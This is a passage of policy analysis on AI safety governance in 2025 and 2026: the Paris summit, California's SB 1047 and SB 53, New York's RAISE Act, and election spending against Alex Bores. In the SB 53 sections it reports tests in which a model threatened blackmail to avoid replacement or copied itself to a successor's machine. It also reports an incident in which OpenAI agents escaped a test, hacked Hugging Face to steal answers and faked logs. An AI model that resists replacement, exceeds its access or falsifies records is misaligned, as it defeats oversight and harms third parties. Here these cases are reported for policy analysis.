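Three weeks later France hosted the AI Action Summit, the next full summit in the series that began at Bletchley. The policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, describes it in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit*. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment. Speakers at the opening dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and the organisers put the new International AI Safety Report in a back room. Researchers and companies who wanted to present safety work had to book hotels around the city. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he was not there to talk about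 AI safety and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, although it barely mentioned the dangers discussed at Bletchley. Britain said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

The published case for concern had grown between the two summits. Bengio and about 100 other experts had just completed the most thorough review of the evidence so far, and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that some former sceptics were taking claims about very powerful AI more seriously as models passed a series of difficult tests. Officials had more information than in 2023 but did less, which the awareness theory does not easily explain.

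Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, lists several possible reasons for the change, including new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition. The change of president best explains the American reversal, since the repeal was a campaign promise. Competition probably mattered too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released an impressive model only weeks before Paris. Vance may have been wrong about the risks, but he had clearly heard the arguments and thought that slowing American companies was the greater danger.

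### What survived

The British institute kept its staff and its access to models, though the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Request in the pause letter | Britain and the US by the end of 2023 | Position in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A six-month pause or a moratorium | Nothing | Nothing |
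| Regulators dedicated to AI | Plans for two testing institutes with no power over companies | Both existed under new names |
| Tracking of very large AI systems | Biden's reporting rule | Revoked |
| Liability for harm | No new national law | No new national law |
| Public money for safety research | £100 million in Britain | British institute still funded |

Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, argues that the new names reflect a real loss. Both bodies narrowed their work to security threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and the British one removed language about unequal outcomes and public accountability from its website. When Britain and the United States also proposed renaming the international network of institutes, the other members refused. The director of South Korea's institute told them that safety risks "don't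 suddenly disappear". Rachovitsa is right about the loss of work on bias and other social harms, but Britain had not abandoned its concern about more extreme risks. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, still said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

Testing survived partly because it is useful to governments with different priorities. Whittlestone points out that a government keen on innovation can use a testing body to follow the technology, and one worried about foreign threats can use it to find weaknesses. An institute is also harder for a new minister to abolish because it has employees, a budget and working relationships, whereas the reporting rule was a few paragraphs in an order.

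The companies also gave up little in the testing. TIME reports that British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and the officials dropped the request, deciding that good relations with the companies mattered more. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, but it often did not disclose its findings or whether companies had acted on them. It had become the most advanced government testing programme in the world, yet it could not order a company to fix anything.

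The International AI Safety Report survived for similar reasons. It reviews evidence without recommending particular laws, and about 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel, so no single government could easily shut it down. A second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the summits have continued to grow and already have future hosts. But higher attendance does not mean that countries agree on the risks, as Paris showed.

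### Did the warnings help the big companies?

On the day the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the statement was a marketing ploy. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. Some critics suspected a plan to keep out competitors. A rule that costs $20 million a year to follow is a small expense for a company spending billions but could ruin a start-up. Vance made this argument in Paris, telling leaders to be wary when large companies ask for safety regulation.

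In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising Trump on AI, made a nearly opposite charge, accusing Open Philanthropy of paying for a global campaign of fear (Fortune, 2025). His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show what American donors achieved. Still, Sacks and the critics of big companies could both be partly right if safety rules hurt the whole industry but hurt small firms most.

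The pause letter does not fit well with the theory that the warnings served the leading companies. OpenAI had the strongest model, so a halt on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have let its rivals catch up. Musk is an exception among the signers, since he founded a competitor, xAI, that same year. Biden's threshold also exempted start-ups, because hardly any could afford so much computing. The theory fits better with open models, which anyone can download and modify. Michael Frank of CSIS noticed that most of the scepticism about them at Bletchley was aimed at Meta, which gave its models away. Rules against open release could have hurt Meta and helped OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the prospect of such rules may be one reason Meta's leaders did not sign.

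Although the companies never got a licensing system that shut out competitors, they gained regular access to heads of government and considerable influence over how testing would work. The retreat over model weights is the best evidence for this part of the objection, though it points more to government dependence on the companies than to a plot by them. How the companies responded when legislators proposed costly rules is a better test of their sincerity than whether they signed a one-sentence statement.

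Some critics cared less about the companies' motives than about what the warnings left out. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI researcher, and her colleagues at the DAIR Institute replied to the pause letter by calling for attention to harms that were already happening. During the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a faulty algorithm that cuts off an older man's health care is not "existential for him". Most civil society groups in London that week had not received invitations to the summit and met at the British Library instead. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that governments had once worried so much about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that they paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws behind everyday theft and disruption.

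Extinction did not crowd out other harms in most of what governments did in 2023, though Martin's comparison is a good reason to watch how they divide their time. Biden's order dealt with discrimination and workers, and Sunak asked his institute to examine bias and misinformation as well as the most extreme risks. The distraction objection is strongest when applied to the Bletchley guest list. The headline experiments described earlier also showed little crowding out in public opinion. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a study of 74 newspaper opinion articles about AI in Sweden, found a growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, despite the publicity about extinction. Britain later dropped much of its work on social harms, but it was also turning away from the language of safety altogether.

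### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The institute's website lists 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the pause letter.

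The 2025 statement on superintelligence is hard to link to any government decision. The United States, Britain and China did not prohibit superintelligence in the months that followed, and no head of government responded with anything like Sunak's summit. The 2023 extinction statement drew only hundreds of signers but had a clearer effect on policy. Officials seem to have cared more about who signed than how many did, though three documents are too few to establish a rule. The extinction statement also came out when leaders were looking for something to say about ChatGPT, and it let them choose their own response. The 2025 statement asked governments for one measure that required a large sacrifice, at a time when the American administration wanted to speed AI up.

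A broad coalition may have an effect eventually, especially if it gives Republican politicians allies on their own side. But repeated warnings also give critics an easy reply. When Anthropic issued a new call in June 2026, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) pointed out that humans were still around three years after the pause letter and that American unemployment was only 4.3%. The letter's signers had not predicted a catastrophe by 2026, so this is little evidence about whether they were right. It may still persuade an official who remembers the first warning and has since seen AI become an ordinary part of office work.

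## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and the law of 2025

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, made the first serious American attempt to turn warnings about AI catastrophe into binding rules. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a much weaker bill by Wiener.

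### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same threshold as Biden's reporting rule, if the computing cost more than $100 million. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before training began, to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan clear enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

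This ban went further than anything the British or American government had done in 2023. Each developer would have judged the risk for itself, without needing a licence. If a developer broke the rules, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages and asked a court to order changes. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. A company that had spent $500 million on computing could therefore have owed up to $50 million for a first violation and up to $150 million for a repeat.

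### Who wanted it and who did not

The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. CalMatters (2024) reported that Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk also supported the bill, partly because they thought the federal government had done too little. Wiener presented it as a modest step that would legally require the safety testing companies had already promised to Biden and other leaders.

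No frontier model had caused a catastrophe, so supporters relied on expert judgement and laboratory results. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to seek out toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons within six hours. In an exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four possible pandemic pathogens within an hour and learn how someone might make them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited both in its analysis of SB 53. These examples show that AI can make dangerous information easier to find, but not that an amateur could build a weapon. The MIT exercise also had no comparison group using only a search engine.

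OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made many of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as a global centre of AI.

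Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and academics such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford worried especially about the bill's effect on open models. If developers could be sued over strangers' modifications, they might stop releasing such models. Start-ups and universities, which the bill did not regulate directly, would then lose tools they depend on. This was probably the opponents' best argument. Wiener partly addressed it by limiting the shutdown rule to models the developer controls. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, developers would also be liable only for harm they had caused or materially enabled. But a developer such as Meta would still have had to guess what a court might count as enabling.

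Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Newsom opposing the bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nancy Pelosi, also a Democrat, criticised it separately. Newsom could therefore veto the bill without breaking with his party's leaders in Washington.

### Polls and votes

Nathan Calvin, one of the sponsors' lawyers, said in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that the "vast majority of Californians" supported the bill. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, published an August 2024 poll in which 70% of Californians supported it and 13% opposed it. But a Chamber of Commerce poll found 28% in favour and 46% against.

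The institute's question described safety tests, and liability for companies that failed to take precautions against catastrophe. The Chamber's question mentioned orders from state bureaucrats, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups, and jobs leaving California. The Chamber's wording was more misleading, because the bill's cost threshold would have excluded nearly every start-up. But the institute's wording also encouraged people to agree, because it mentioned catastrophe but not costs. The 42-point gap in support suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the bill and were reacting to the description they had just read.

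Legislators strongly supported the bill. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows that the Senate first passed it by 32 votes to 1, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16, with 15 not voting, and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years, so the decision was effectively Newsom's.

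### The veto message

Newsom accepted much of the campaigners' case. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and said California might be right to act alone, especially if Congress did nothing.

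He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and the computing used to train them. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards to even a model's most basic functions. He wanted any solution to be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, but did not explain what such an analysis would have to find.

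The objection about small models had some merit. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million cost threshold would only have risen with inflation, so the law would never have covered a cheap model, however dangerous. However, this is a better argument for extending the rules to small models than for having no rules for large ones, and extending them would have hurt the start-ups that opponents wanted to protect. The objection about use was weaker. A general-purpose model that drafts emails may also be able to help someone attack a power grid, and its developer cannot know in advance which task a customer will choose. In that case, regulating the model's abilities makes more sense than regulating each use.

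Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Newsom does begin his veto message by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His treatment of the next bill makes it easier to judge whether he feared the industry or agreed with it.

### The expert report and SB 53

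On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The group's three leaders were Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the bill's supporters had some reason to expect the group's report to recommend doing very little.

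In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would design their own precautions and disclose how these worked, and others would check their claims. The report supported incident reporting, independent evaluation of models and wider protection for whistleblowers. One of its arguments for disclosure was that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about cancer. It also advised officials to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what search engines and other existing technologies already create.

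Wiener amended SB 53 in July to include many of these ideas, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. By September, he had narrowed the bill in 13 ways to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly committee. He had dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8.

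SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No ban |
| Liability | Attorney general could sue for damages and penalties | Attorney general can sue for penalties only |
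| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None required |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down before training starts | Not required |
| Published safety plan | Required, with the full version open to the attorney general | Required, plus a report with each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some incidents that only raised the risk of harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; most categories require actual harm |
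| Whistleblowers | Protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects employees whose work involves critical safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computing costs, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's most important provision, California *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lets the attorney general sue a large developer that fails to follow its own safety plan. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce. But the company decides what to promise, and it can weaken the plan later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

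The penalties are small, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can face one. The San Francisco Public Press also criticised the whistleblower rules for leaving out thousands of junior staff, freelancers and outside partners, though California's general protections for reporting lawbreaking still cover employees.

### Why Newsom signed the second bill

One explanation is that Newsom had better evidence in 2025. If so, SB 53 should have fixed the faults he found in SB 1047 without being much weaker, because evidence of danger had grown. By 2025 the Assembly committee could cite an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude showed an intention to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and another in which a model copied its code to the computer meant for its successor. These tests were artificial, and the committee noted that experts disagreed about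 what the results meant, but they still added to the evidence. SB 53 still required less of companies than SB 1047 had.

SB 53 also did not resolve Newsom's main objection, that the vetoed bill overlooked small models. It kept the threshold based on computing power and added one based on revenue, which further excludes small developers. The expert group had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model. The Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups quoted that warning in their letter about the bill. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so his concern about small models probably did not decide the veto.

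The expert report still mattered because it gave Wiener a design for a second bill and Newsom a respectable reason to support it. But it had the most influence where companies had to change little to follow its advice. Companies already published safety plans, and SB 53 made those compulsory. Independent checking was just as central to the report's principle of "trust but verify", yet Wiener removed the audits when companies objected.

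A second explanation is that SB 53 burdened companies less. If so, the changes should have removed what companies disliked most, and companies should have fought the bill less. The record fits this well. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it would formalise practices that "many other frontier AI companies already follow", and contrasted it with the technical mandates in SB 1047. The Chamber of Commerce offered to drop its opposition in return for further changes. The American city trials described earlier showed a similar pattern.

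Some companies and investors still objected. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reports that OpenAI told Newsom that AI companies should only have to follow federal standards, and that Andreessen Horowitz suggested some California bills might be unconstitutional. Newsom was therefore willing to disappoint part of the industry, at least when the bill required little of companies and a leading company supported it.

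A third explanation is that politics had changed. If so, Newsom would have been more willing in 2025 to sign any AI safety law, including a costly one. His veto message had cited work at the federal AI Safety Institute as a sign that experts were dealing with the risks. Since then Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Congress had come close to stopping states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Newsom had said that California might need to act in the absence of federal law, and he now had a stronger reason to do so. This helps explain why he wanted a law, but not why Wiener had to cut this one so heavily.

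Lower cost is the best supported of the three explanations, though politics also made signing more attractive. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody sent Newsom a bill as strict as SB 1047 in 2025, and he might have signed one. Either way, the awareness theory does not explain the veto well, because Newsom had said in 2024 that the danger was real and that the state should act on it.

### The law since January 2026

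SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details instead.

That month the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation. OpenAI had rated a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said that under OpenAI's own safety plan, this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the plan required them only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, but admitted that the plan's wording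 was "ambiguous".

The dispute exposes a weakness in letting companies write the rules that bind them. The state can enforce a precise plan more easily than a vague one, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". In September 2026 the group made a second accusation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

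SB 53 faced a more serious test in the summer, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers. Around 700 agents took part, and some faked parts of their activity logs. Yet at a legislative hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. Nobody had been hurt, and the law requires a report of deception by a model only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators, who had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

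Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. This is plausible, since the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might have disputed that the hack met that last condition. Either way, the bill would have required the company to have an annual audit by someone whose questions it could not limit so easily. It is much less certain that an audit would have prevented the escape. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had signed the 2024 letter, said they did not regret it, and Khanna repeated that regulation should be federal.

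The hack changed other positions. In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom signed two bills that set standards for independent AI audits and create a state registry of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). He also ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents. Audits and shutdown were both prominent in the bill he had vetoed, though ordering research into a shutdown mechanism is a much weaker step than requiring one. The hack seems to have moved him further than two years of warnings did. But public alarm about AI was also rising sharply that month, so he could have been responding as much to voters as to the hack.

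Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company but does not mention SB 53. California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law in its first ten months. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

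Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call it a "critical first step" and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. They also say that California needs more information about serious incidents and a stronger system for evaluating models. Several contributors helped develop the approach they are assessing, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, but their criticisms match what happened in the summer. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly risk summaries companies must file could become a formality unless officials analyse them. The public cannot check whether they do, because the summaries are confidential. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature a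 yearly account of the incidents companies have reported, without naming the companies.

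## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against its author

In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, the New York legislature passed a much stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it with Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat and former computer engineer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislative leaders agreed to replace most of its text. By then Bores was running for Congress, and the AI industry's main political group had picked him as its first target.

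### The bill the legislature passed

The sponsors relied partly on what AI companies had published about their own products. Their press release, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (New York State Senate), cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, defined by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as in California. Before releasing such a model, a company had to publish a safety plan and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical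 harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model acting almost alone in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

The ban on release resembled the one in SB 1047. Bores and Gounardes slightly addressed Newsom's complaint about cheaper models by covering "distilled" models, which a developer trains to imitate a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. But a start-up that distilled someone else's model would still have been exempt, because the duties applied only to companies that had spent $100 million.

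The original version also included independent audits and whistleblower protections. The sponsors removed both before the vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores said state labour law already covered most, if not all, of what the whistleblower section would have protected. MultiState does not name anyone who asked for the audits to be removed.

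### What Hochul changed

A New York governor can bargain over a bill after it has passed, signing it in return for legislative leaders' agreement to pass a second bill that amends it. Hochul opened the talks with a near-copy of SB 53 and reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes an apparent stalemate, after which the legislators won back several provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amending bill on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027.

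| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Final law | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of company size | $100 million spent on training computing | $500 million in annual revenue | Hochul |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remained | Company must assess and report the risk | Hochul |
| Distilled models | Covered | Not covered | Hochul, by copying California |
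| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Hochul |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Hochul proposed 15 days and legislators restored 72 hours |
| Safety plans | Detailed account of testing | Detailed account of how the company will handle each risk | Legislators, who strengthened California's wording |
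| Oversight | Attorney general and emergency officials | New office that can write further rules, paid for by the companies | Legislators |

The change from spending to revenue could matter a good deal. City & State points out that some developers have billions of dollars in venture capital but hardly any revenue, and that Chinese developers also tend to earn less. One change made the law slightly broader by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

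The changes followed pressure from the technology industry, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The bill's sponsors said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that large technology firms had spent millions lobbying against it. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California. Hochul argued that two leading technology states should have one benchmark while Washington did nothing. That is reasonable, because different rules in every state would burden even companies that want to comply. But aligning the laws also meant that companies got the concessions Wiener had made in California without having to win them again in New York.

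Like Newsom, Hochul accepted the warning about AI's dangers but rejected the most expensive rules. She signed the bill the same month President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and said that she, unlike the federal government, cared about protecting people from AI's harms.

### The first target

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched it in August 2025. It supports a single federal framework for AI instead of separate state laws. It closely fits Olson's idea of a concentrated interest, because four people gave nearly all its money. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) lists $75.5 million in contributions by the end of March 2026, of which $75 million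 came from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Brockman and his wife Anna.

The group buys most of its advertising through two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) explains that the group copied this arrangement from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024, Fairshake built a very large fund, spent it against candidates who favoured strict rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties.

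Think Big's first advertisement against Bores came out on 10 December 2025, nine days before Hochul signed his bill. It said the RAISE Act would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. It also said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive, were backing Bores, a claim that Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found inaccurate. In January the advertisements turned to his former job at Palantir, a data company, and Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter that did not stop them (City & State (2026)). Bores said he had left Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement, according to an AP story in Newsday (2026). Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir. Attacking Bores over Palantir suggests that the group did not expect Manhattan Democrats to reject a candidate for regulating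 AI.

Leading the Future came to support the final RAISE Act while still opposing Bores. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), it opposed him largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. Bores could not have directly restored that version from Congress, so the campaign made most sense as a way to keep a determined regulator out of Congress or to warn other legislators.

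### $27 million for one nomination

Federal filings show how much Think Big spent on the attack. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) put its total in the race at $1.22 million in mid-February, and a later filing put it at $6.47 million on 10 June. The final total was $8.16 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which compiles the filings.

People who wanted stricter AI rules spent more than twice as much to help Bores. Their largest organisation was Public First Action, a nonprofit that funds several super PACs. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the Public First network in late 2025 to oppose groups such as Leading the Future. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged a further $3.5 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg,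 2026) put the total for Bores at $19 million. Only $5.5 million of that appears in Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*, a snapshot from 4 June, so roughly 70% seems to have come in the last three weeks of the campaign.

Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million, but a spokesman for the group told CNBC that it could use the money only to educate the public about AI policy. It is therefore a little imprecise to say that Anthropic paid for Bores's campaign. But the donation could have let the group spend more of its other money on elections.

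Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Assemblymember Micah Lasher, who won 41,940 votes (38.9%) to Bores's 37,637 (34.9%). The $19 million came to about $505 for each vote Bores received.

### Why Bores lost

Lasher had the stronger local position. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, had endorsed him in February (Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026)), and West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) calls him the establishment's candidate. Lasher easily carried the Upper West Side, where Nadler's support had been strongest, while Bores did best in areas with younger voters. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind Lasher. With Think Big's spending on attacks, the money opposing Bores came to about $18 million, so his side's financial advantage was much smaller than it looked.

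Voters also cared about other issues. The race was in the country's most heavily Jewish congressional district, and the candidates' views on Israel were a key focus, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). In a national survey that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, even after rising more than any other. Voters who did care about AI had little reason to prefer Bores, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Carson told AP before the vote that his side would win either way.

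These local matters probably explain most of the result. But Bores would have won if 2,152 people, about 2% of those who voted, had switched to him from Lasher. In a race that close, the $8 million of attacks, Bloomberg's money, or the argument over Israel could each have made the difference.

Nathan Calvin, one of the lawyers behind SB 1047, thinks the attack helped Bores more than it hurt him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Calvin says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. The attacks brought Bores national attention and money. Larsen said he got involved because of threats to "make examples" of candidates who wanted regulation.

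The polls support Calvin only in part. One firm still had Bores at 9% in early February, two months after the advertisements began. A few weeks later a Public First Action poll put him first with 20% (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*), but two other firms polling at about the same time had him at 11%. GQR's two polls give the best comparison. Between early March and mid-May, Bores rose from 11% to 26%, but Lasher rose from 11% to 23% without any AI super PAC attacking him. Much of Bores's gain probably came from voters settling on the leading candidates, as they usually do in a crowded race.

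The money spent to defend Bores also gave his opponents something to attack. Jack Schlossberg, who finished third, told Bores in a debate that he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". After winning, Lasher told both companies he would not take his cues from either.

### Whether other legislators took the hint

Bores had warned that the spending would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI, and he repeated this in *The Nation* a week before the vote (Bores (2026), in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*). Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians, and that Leading the Future was telling them they would become targets if they pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. If that was the aim, the group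 could succeed even though Lasher agreed with Bores about AI.

So far there is more evidence that politicians ignored the signal than that they obeyed it. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign for the state Senate, and won the same day Bores lost. In November, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written major AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

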